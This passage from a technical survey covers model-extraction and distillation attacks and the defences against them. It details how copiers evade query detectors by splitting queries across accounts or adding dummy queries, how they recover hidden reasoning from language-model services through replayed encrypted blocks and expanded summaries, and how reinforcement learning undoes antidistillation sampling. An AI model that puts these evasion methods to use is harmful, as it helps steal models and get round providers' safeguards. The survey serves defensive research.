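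Noise designed for a particular attack can do much better. A defence called Order Disguise targets attackers who fit a polynomial and choose its degree from the data. It adds small errors that make a needlessly high degree look best, so the copy predicts badly. The ratio of the copy's error to the utility loss can grow without limit as the number of queries increases. But the owner has to know how the attacker will fit the data.

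These theorems have little bearing on robustness. They concern average squared error and assume the attacker draws queries from the same distribution as honest users, whereas BEST and DFHL-RS deliberately alter their images. A copy whose outputs are all off by the same constant also has the same slopes as the original, so it could be just as smooth.

### Suspicious queries

PRADA, a detector from 2019, records how far each new query is from the nearest earlier query by the same customer. It assumes that an honest customer's distances follow a bell curve and raises an alarm when they stop doing so. This can detect Papernot and colleagues' method, which creates new queries by changing every pixel's value in a digit image by the same amount λ. With 784 pixels and λ = 0.1, nearly every new query is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the image it came from, so the distances cluster at 2.8 instead of following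 a bell curve.

Yao and colleagues point out that PRADA cannot detect an attacker whose distances between queries look normally distributed. An attacker can calculate these distances before sending anything, then add dummy queries to make them fit the normal curve. In their comparison of detectors, Yao and colleagues credit PRADA with catching attacks based on adversarial examples, but not attacks that use unrelated photographs or generated images. An honest customer could also trigger it, for example by uploading nearly identical video frames.

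BEST has a different pattern that a detector might flag. Its 500,000 queries come from only 5,000 photographs, so each photograph arrives about 100 times in slightly different versions. But a copier with 100 accounts could use a new account for each round, so that no account sends the same photograph twice.

FDINET, Yao and colleagues' own detector, compares queries using the original model's internal representations. For each class, the owner picks training images that the model classifies with high confidence. The detector measures how far a query's representation is from those of the chosen images at several layers of the network, then passes the distances to a classifier trained to recognise attacks. An attacker cannot calculate these distances exactly without the original's weights, but Yao and colleagues also tested attackers who use a public network to make their queries look more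 normal.

In tests on six extraction attacks and four image datasets, FDINET caught every instance of two data-free attacks, DFME and DaST. On a dataset of traffic signs, it needed only 50 queries to raise an alarm, with an average confidence of 96.08%. It also identified colluding accounts with more than 91% accuracy by looking for queries that are distorted in similar ways.

Images near a class boundary are probably far from the confident examples, so FDINET might detect BEST too. For the same reason, it might flag an honest customer with blurred or unusual images, such as a hospital that sends the original model only its difficult scans.

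If the detector needs 50 queries from an account, an attacker can send only 49 from each. BEST would then need about 10,200 accounts. That is plausible for a large operation, since Anthropic reported in February 2026 that a single proxy network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. To catch such an attack, the detector would have to link the accounts to each other.

Anthropic looks for the same kind of link between accounts. A single prompt in a distillation campaign may look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill look suspicious. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Proxy networks make these patterns harder to spot by mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which hide the campaign much as dummy queries hide an attack from PRADA. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks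 for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudulent accounts used most. These checks also burden honest applicants in those groups.

### Making each answer cost computation

With proof of work, a customer must solve a puzzle before receiving an answer. A common puzzle is to find a number whose hash, a scrambled string of bits computed from it, begins with b zeros. This takes about 2^b attempts, but the service can check the solution by computing a single hash. The owner estimates how much information each answer reveals about the model and sets b higher for answers that reveal more.

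A computer that tries a million numbers a second would need about one second for an ordinary query with b = 20 and more than two minutes for a highly revealing one with b = 27. BEST's 500,000 queries would take this computer six days at b = 20 and about two years at b = 27. DFHL-RS's 38.4 million queries would take more than 160 years at b = 27. Using extra accounts does not by itself reduce the total work, but it might reduce the work required for each answer if the owner tracks revealed information separately for each account.

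Proof of work particularly affects attacks that copy robustness. BEST and DFHL-RS send many queries, and as their copies improve, they choose images closer to the original's boundaries, where answers tend to reveal most. The defence also applies to hard labels as much as to probabilities. It might push a thief to have the original label 5,000 ordinary photographs once, which would take about an hour and a half at b = 20, and then use adversarial training. The thief's model would then get its robustness from that training rather than from the original.

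Honest customers with unusual photographs would also face harder puzzles. A customer on a phone might wait much longer than a thief with rented graphics cards, which can compute hashes far faster. This limits how hard the owner can make the puzzles.

### Answers that teach poorly

Language-model owners can also change the text their models produce so that it is still useful to readers but bad for training a copy. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling (ADS), from 2025. A model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) according to the probabilities it has calculated. ADS shifts these probabilities towards tokens that should make a student, meaning a model trained on the text, perform worse.

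The owner cannot see the copier's student, so ADS uses a small stand-in with weights θ. Let g be the gradient of the stand-in's loss on the tasks that the owner wants to protect, such as mathematics. Training on a token y after a text x moves the weights along the gradient of log p_θ(y|x), so the effect on the loss is proportional to the product of the two gradients. A small step h gives an approximation for every token at once:

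$$\Delta(y) = \frac{\log p_{\theta+hg}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x)}{h} \;\approx\; g\cdot\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The teacher then samples from

$$\tilde p(y\mid x) \;\propto\; p_T(y\mid x)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda\Delta(y)}$$

where p_T is the teacher's usual probability, τ is the sampling temperature and λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 this is ordinary sampling. A larger λ harms the student more, but it also makes the teacher choose tokens that it would normally avoid.

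In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) put the trade-off on school mathematics problems at about a 40% loss of accuracy for the student in return for a 20% loss for the teacher. Honest users face other harms too. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that ADS adds computation to every answer. It also found that ADS can make the reasoning switch language or break into meaningless fragments even when the final answer is correct, so measuring only the teacher's accuracy misses this damage.

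### Tests against copiers who adapt

Early tests of these defences assumed a copier who sends each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Such tests give an upper bound on a defence's effectiveness, because a more sophisticated copier can only do better. *DistillGuard* (2026), which also tests defences this way, follows the same reasoning but calls the result a lower bound.

Libon and colleagues describe a copier by how many queries it can make, how many different questions it has, and what the service's interface allows. They gave their copier 5,231 questions and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The ADS defence often produces repetitive passages, and deleting these before training made the student significantly more accurate than the original evaluation of ADS had reported. The deletion required no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence. A copier with more queries than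 questions can also repeat a question whenever the answer is wrong.

Some interfaces let the user write the beginning of the model's answer. Libon and colleagues found that whether ADS counts as effective depends on details like this. Anthropic removed the option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested an adaptive student, which gives more weight to the most useful examples, on two sets of mathematics problems. It recovered substantially more ability from defended answers than earlier tests had suggested. They also proposed a defence that needs less computation, which combines the teacher's probabilities with those of a stand-in student as the teacher writes. Defences that need more computation had much less of an advantage against the adaptive student over this simpler defence, which also kept the reasoning more readable.

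Defences that alter the style or structure of the reasoning have held up better against paraphrasing. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), paraphrasing the altered reasoning made the student model even worse, because it destroyed more of the reasoning's structure. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) found that a paragraph-level paraphraser could not remove the changes its defence made to the style. But paraphrasing is a fairly weak attack, and the same paper treats rewriting by a modern language model as a stronger one.

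In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) make the more fundamental objection that a serious copier would train the student by reinforcement learning after distillation. They distilled a 0.5-billion-parameter student from a teacher protected by ADS at three strengths.

| Strength of ADS | Loss of teacher's accuracy (relative) | Student after reinforcement learning |
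|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Almost the same as a student of the undefended teacher |
| Mild | 30% | Almost the same as a student of the undefended teacher |
| High | 86% | Still worse |

At the low and mild settings, the students also outperformed one trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the copier still gained from the defended answers. The high setting worked only because the teacher had become very bad. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

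One reason may be that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve at least occasionally. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A student model that solves a problem only 5% of the time scores poorly on an ordinary test, but it has a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make the successful approaches more likely. A defence that lowers the student's success rate without reducing it to zero may therefore only delay the copier.

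Both models in the ADS experiment were small, and the tasks were mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning may repair less of the damage on tasks where correct answers are harder to recognise.

### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Most providers keep the model's exact reasoning secret and show users a summary, which makes it harder for honest users to check how the model reached its answer. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed two further measures. One summarises the reasoning between the tool's actions, and the other silently adds descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions.

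Summaries may still contain enough to learn from. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand summaries and final answers into full-length reasoning, then trained a student on the result. The expanded reasoning only had to be about as useful for training as the original, not match it. After reinforcement learning, the student improved about as much as one trained on the full reasoning. They ran this comparison with open models, whose full reasoning was available, and also applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6.

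This result is consistent with OpenAI's internal study, in which the student trained on exact reasoning stayed ahead after reinforcement learning only at the largest amount of computation tested. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct approximate reasoning. Leaving steps out of the answers themselves would reveal less, but a mathematician who asks for a proof also needs those steps.

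Hiding the reasoning may also make refusals harder to copy, because the copier no longer sees the original's grounds for them.

### The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic reported

Some services send a model's hidden reasoning to the customer's computer in encrypted form, and the computer sends it back with the next request. In the July 2026 campaign against OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware, one method was to copy this encrypted block from one conversation into another and ask the model there to decode it. The attackers did not break the encryption itself. OpenAI removed a way to replay another user's block and added checks that withhold an answer if it might expose reasoning.

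In November, OpenAI reported the results of an internal test in which automated attackers adapted their attempts to the model's responses. When the attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, they succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated safeguards. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable. OKdiario reported that the attacks came from six models.

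If the 16,000 requests in the July campaign had succeeded as often as the attacks in this test, about 8,600 would have succeeded at the old rate and 32 at the new one. The model and the safeguards changed together, so the test does not separate their effects. Human attackers might also find methods that the six models did not.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new measures have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. In The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company specifies that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is 10 to 100 times lower than before. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* says the measures include controls on moving reasoning between accounts and a two-stage classifier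 that blocks attempts to extract it. Anthropic also bans persistent offenders, caps their usage or bills them for blocked queries.

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate of less than 0.1% for the safeguards. If the rate is per request, they would wrongly block fewer than 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. The company says it has also turned away significant revenue. Its estimate of the reduction counts only the extraction it recognises, so the later figure would omit any method it has not detected.

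Neither company's figures measure whether copying from ordinary answers has slowed. OpenAI tested whether attackers could recover hidden reasoning, and Anthropic counted the reasoning that distillers extracted. A copier can still collect final answers, summaries and records of tool use, and Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that, after reinforcement learning, these may be nearly as useful as hidden reasoning. Account bans should reduce this collection too. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, but that count does not measure how many answers copiers still obtain. Anthropic warned in February that new accounts replace the banned ones.

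## Protections that persist in a copy

Defences against copying can fail, so an owner may also want protections that persist in a copy. Differential privacy for the training records carries over, provided the copier has no other access to those records, but robustness and refusals carry over less reliably. An owner can also remove a dangerous skill from the original, so that a copy cannot learn it from the original's answers, or mark the original in a way that shows up in copies.

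### Distilling a robust model on purpose

Robustness transfers best when the owner makes the copy. A company that wants its face recogniser to run on a phone, for example, can distil a small robust model from its large one. The trainer attacks the current copy Ô to find the worst permitted change δ* to each training image x. The copy then learns to give the altered image the probabilities that the original O gave the unaltered one:

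$$\min_{\hat O}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_O(x)\,\|\,P_{\hat O}(x+\delta^*)\big)\Big] \quad \text{where} \quad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\hat O, x+\delta, y)$$

P_O and P_Ô are the two models' class probabilities. This is adversarial training with the original's probabilities in place of the true labels. Lee and Chung analyse its two-class form. The trainer needs the original's probabilities for each image, and still needs labelled images because the attack uses the correct class y.

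Newer methods need more access than that. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CGARD, which makes two altered versions of each image. The first is hard for the copy to classify, while the second leaves the original at least as confident in the correct class as it was on the unaltered image. CGARD searches for versions that make the copy's prediction on the first differ as much as possible from the original's prediction on the second, then trains the copy on the original's outputs for both. The search follows the original's gradients for ten steps per image in each of 300 passes through the training set, which is easy for the original's owner but impossible for a customer of an ordinary prediction service.

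The original model in the CIFAR-10 experiments was a WideResNet trained with squeeze training, a form of adversarial training. It had 84.8% clean accuracy and 54.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Each cell in the table gives the same two measures for a smaller model. RSLAD and AdaAD are earlier distillation methods.

| Method | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training, no original | 82.5%, 48.0% | 80.0%, 45.1% |
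| Squeeze training, no original | 83.4%, 50.0% | 80.1%, 47.1% |
| ARD | 83.3%, 50.0% | 81.8%, 48.7% |
| RSLAD | 83.0%, 51.5% | 83.1%, 50.3% |
| AdaAD | 84.3%, 52.0% | 83.9%, 50.0% |
| CGARD | 83.0%, 52.5% | 82.2%, 50.9% |

The best ResNet-18 copy kept 97% of the original's robust accuracy, compared with 82% for the thief's copy made with DFHL-RS and 61% for the one made with BEST. But a ResNet-18 trained by squeeze training alone reached 50.0%, so the original's answers added only about 2.5 percentage points, and with ARD they added nothing. Most of the robustness came from the labelled images and the adversarial training, which a copier with the same data could supply without the original. The leading methods differ by less than a percentage point, and the results don't include a range over repeated runs, so the exact order of the methods may be due to chance.

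The choice of original model can affect a copy's robustness more than the choice of distillation method. Lee and Chung distilled each of two robust models into smaller ones using five methods. Copies of one original averaged 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and copies of the other averaged 50.6%. The original with the more robust copies was much less certain about the training images that a small model cannot learn to classify robustly. Its average entropy on those images was 1.88, close to the maximum of about 2.3 for ten classes, while the other's was 0.06.

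Across a wider set of public models, originals with higher robust accuracy tended to have copies with lower robust accuracy. Lee and Chung therefore suggest that the owner adversarially train one reference model, collect the training images it fails on, and pick the original with the highest entropy on those images under attack.

Hard labels hide this uncertainty from a thief, which may be one reason why the hard-label version of ARD overfitted so badly.

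### Leaving a skill out of the original

A copy cannot learn a skill from the original's answers if the original lacks that skill. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text on biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the main training set. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

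The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder of two tests of the removed knowledge, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the removed subject, over ten times as much retraining as safeguards added after training had withstood. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activations when the model processes harmful text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A thief with stolen weights could therefore accidentally remove such a safeguard while adapting the model to a harmless task.

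Resistance to retraining has limits too. The longest retraining attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a company could train for far longer. The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining followed by a prompt containing the relevant text.

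O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the owner of a hosted service could use this weakness by filtering the model and connecting it to a restricted database for trusted customers, such as vaccine researchers. Someone copying the model through an ordinary account would then collect no answers based on the database, though someone who obtained a trusted account could collect them.

Filtering removed much less of the hacking skill in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking-related data from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding. The model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33% (Constantin,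 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The filtered model therefore improved on its predecessor by 48 points, compared with 57.5 for the unfiltered version.

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving the earlier Kimi K3 a large amount of further reinforcement learning, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (IT之家). Much of the new hacking skill probably came from practice at ordinary programming. Programmers have to find flaws in code, so an owner who sells a coding model can't filter out that ability without making the product worse. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, which is more modest than removing the ability.

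### Unlearning before distillation

The owner of a trained model can try to make it unlearn a skill instead of training a new model on filtered data. Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model until it stops showing the skill, but a little further training usually brings the skill back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that a copy of the unlearned model can be safer than the unlearned model itself.

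The researchers first trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model's outputs until the match was almost perfect. One student started from the bilingual model and the other from random weights. When both were retrained on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model learned it much faster. Its weights still contained knowledge of Korean that had not shown in its outputs.

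Ordinary copies lose robustness for the same reason, but here the loss is useful because the copy lacks a skill that the original still has but no longer shows.

In practice an owner has no English-only model to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore applied three standard unlearning methods to the bilingual model, and to another model that was meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. Distilling the unlearned models into randomly initialised networks made the lost skills much slower to relearn in every case. Some students resisted relearning nearly as well as models trained on filtered data.

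The benefit depended on how cleanly the first model had unlearned. In arithmetic, the best method left 80% accuracy on the skills to keep and 1.3% on those to remove. The worst method left 62% and 6.8%, and distillation helped less in that case. *DUET* (2026) reports a more extreme failure, in which a student of a crudely unlearned model forgot little of the target subject and lost much of its general knowledge.

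Training a new network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to erase, and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the student starts from random weights. Larger values of α made the skill harder to relearn but required more distillation. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of filtering and full retraining with 60% to 80% of the computation. Only 0.01% of the training data needed labels saying whether it contained the unwanted skill.

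Results were weaker on a larger model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. The method made knowledge related to biological weapons and hacking harder to relearn, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by an average of 4.88 percentage points. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to too little distillation, since the text they used amounted to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

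### Other sources of the removed skill

Removing a skill from the original model only prevents the copy from learning it from that model. Most people who copy a language model start from an already trained model rather than random weights, so their copies resemble the student that started from the bilingual model. If the starting model can exploit software flaws, training it on the answers of an original that lacks this skill may hide the ability without removing it.

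The copier can also train on other data or copy a different model. IT之家 reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test, higher than the filtered Kimi. One owner's filtering therefore does little to keep a skill out of copies when a competitor's model has it. Filtering helps most when the skill is rare and the original would have been the easiest model to learn it from.

### Marks of ownership

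An ownership mark may help the owner prove where a copy came from, but it doesn't make the copy safer to use. The simplest kind is a watermark made of trigger images. The owner adds perhaps 100 unusual images with random labels, such as traffic signs labelled as animals, to the training data, and the model memorises them. To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it the same images and counts how many of the random labels it returns.

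A model with no connection to the original will match some labels by luck. With n triggers and m classes, the probability of at least k matches is

$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\Big)^{j}\Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big)^{n-j}$$

This is the verification formula that Szyller and Asokan use, rewritten to count matches instead of errors. For 100 triggers and ten classes, an unrelated model has about a 30% chance of matching 12 or more of them. Its chance of matching 30 or more is about 1 in 40 million, so even a badly damaged watermark can be strong evidence of copying.

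Trigger images work well for identifying stolen weights, which contain everything the original model memorised. But someone who copies an animal classifier through queries will probably never send it a trigger such as a traffic sign, so the copy has no chance to learn the trigger's label. One way round this, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, is to tie the watermark to the main task. The original learns to process triggers with the same internal features as ordinary images, so a copy that learns those features tends to learn the trigger labels too.

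The second way is to put the watermark in the answers. The service returns wrong labels for a small, secretly chosen share of each customer's queries and records them. If the customer trains a model on the answers, the model may memorise these errors, and the owner can test for them with the formula above. But honest customers also receive wrong labels, and a copier may be able to spot them. For example, a single odd label would stand out among BEST's many versions of the same photograph.

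The same idea can apply to text. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half and makes the model use words from one half slightly more often. A student trained on enough of this text may pick up a weaker form of this bias. If 52% of the student's words came from that half instead of 50%, the difference would reach five standard errors after about 16,000 words, assuming independent word choices. Rewriting the text before training would weaken the mark.

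Dataset inference does not require changing the original model. Models tend to place their decision boundaries further from images they trained on than from new ones, and a copy inherits some of this pattern. The owner measures these distances by altering images until the label changes, then trains a small classifier to tell training images from others using these distances. A suspected copy counts as stolen if it shows the same pattern on the owner's private training images, with a small enough p-value in a statistical test.

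The method uses the same kind of leakage as membership inference, but the owner can combine evidence from thousands of records. If a copy's distances for private and new images differ on average by only a tenth of a standard deviation, a single image provides almost no evidence. About 2,000 images of each kind are enough for a p-value of 0.001.

However, Szyller and Asokan found that dataset inference wrongly identified models as stolen when they had been trained independently on different data from the same source. A hospital that trained its own model on scans similar to the owner's could therefore be falsely accused of theft.

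### Marks that conflict with other protections

An owner may want a model that is robust, private and marked, but these aims can interfere with each other. Szyller and Asokan trained over 1,000 image classifiers to test three ownership marks together with adversarial training and with DP-SGD at ε = 3. The marks were trigger images, dataset inference and radioactive data. Radioactive data marks a dataset instead of a model. The owner makes tiny changes to some of the training images (10% in this study), and a model trained on them has a lower loss on the altered images than on the clean versions. The mark's score is the average difference in loss, and they treated any score below 0.01 as a failure.

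| Measure | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger labels matched, watermark alone | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| With DP-SGD | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| With adversarial training | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Radioactive data score, alone | 0.284 | 0.191 | 0.202 |
| With DP-SGD | 0.091 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| With adversarial training | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training alone | 95% | 69% | 82% |
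| With trigger images | 88% | 51% | 65% |
| With radioactive data | 95% | 69% | 81% |

DP-SGD damages the watermark because a model can learn an unrelated image with a random label only by memorising it, and DP-SGD limits how far any single record can move the weights. Radioactive data survives DP-SGD because many altered images move the weights in the same direction, so their combined effect is large even though each image has a small effect.

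Matched triggers fell by more than 30 percentage points on all three datasets, which Szyller and Asokan counted as a conflict. By their verification formula, however, the watermark fails only on CIFAR-10. The chance that an unrelated model would match 36 of 100 triggers is about three in a trillion. But they measured the watermark on the original model, and a copy made through queries would probably match fewer triggers.

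Adversarial training leaves the watermark intact, but the watermark makes the model less robust. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the randomly labelled triggers create pockets near the ordinary data where an attacker can more easily find a misclassification. Adversarial training does remove the signal left by radioactive data, whose changes to images resemble adversarial examples. It replaces every training image with an adversarial version, which erases the difference that the test measures.

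The robustness figures for CIFAR-10 are doubtful. Szyller and Asokan allowed changes of up to 10/255, yet their adversarially trained network scored 82%, while the best model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison scored 75% at the easier limit of 8/255. Their attack was probably too weak to measure robust accuracy. The drop from 82% to 65% still suggests that the triggers reduce robustness, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

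Dataset inference appeared to conflict with neither protection, and its p-values stayed below 10⁻³⁰ throughout. This may be partly because differential privacy limits the influence of a single record, not of thousands together. But a test that also flags independently trained models as copies might give the same result without detecting any trace of the private records.

Weakening one protection to save the other did not help. Szyller and Asokan had more success when they used ordinary training for the triggers and DP-SGD for everything else. The share of matched triggers rose to 97% on MNIST, 99% on Fashion-MNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy.

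They question whether such a model still counts as differentially private. If the triggers come from public images, the guarantee for the private records should hold, because the extra steps use only the triggers and the weights already protected by DP-SGD. The guarantee doesn't cover the triggers, which need no protection because they are already public.

Separate training did not resolve the conflicts with adversarial training. With triggers, robust accuracy stayed at 51% on Fashion-MNIST and rose only from 65% to 69% on CIFAR-10. The radioactive data scores remained below 0.01.

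These conflicts are harder to notice when different companies supply the parts of a model. Szyller and Asokan describe an owner who buys images that the seller has made radioactive, then trains a model on a platform that adds its own watermark. If the owner uses adversarial training, the seller can no longer trace its data, and the platform's watermark makes the model easier to fool. To avoid this, the seller and the platform would have to disclose their marks before training begins.
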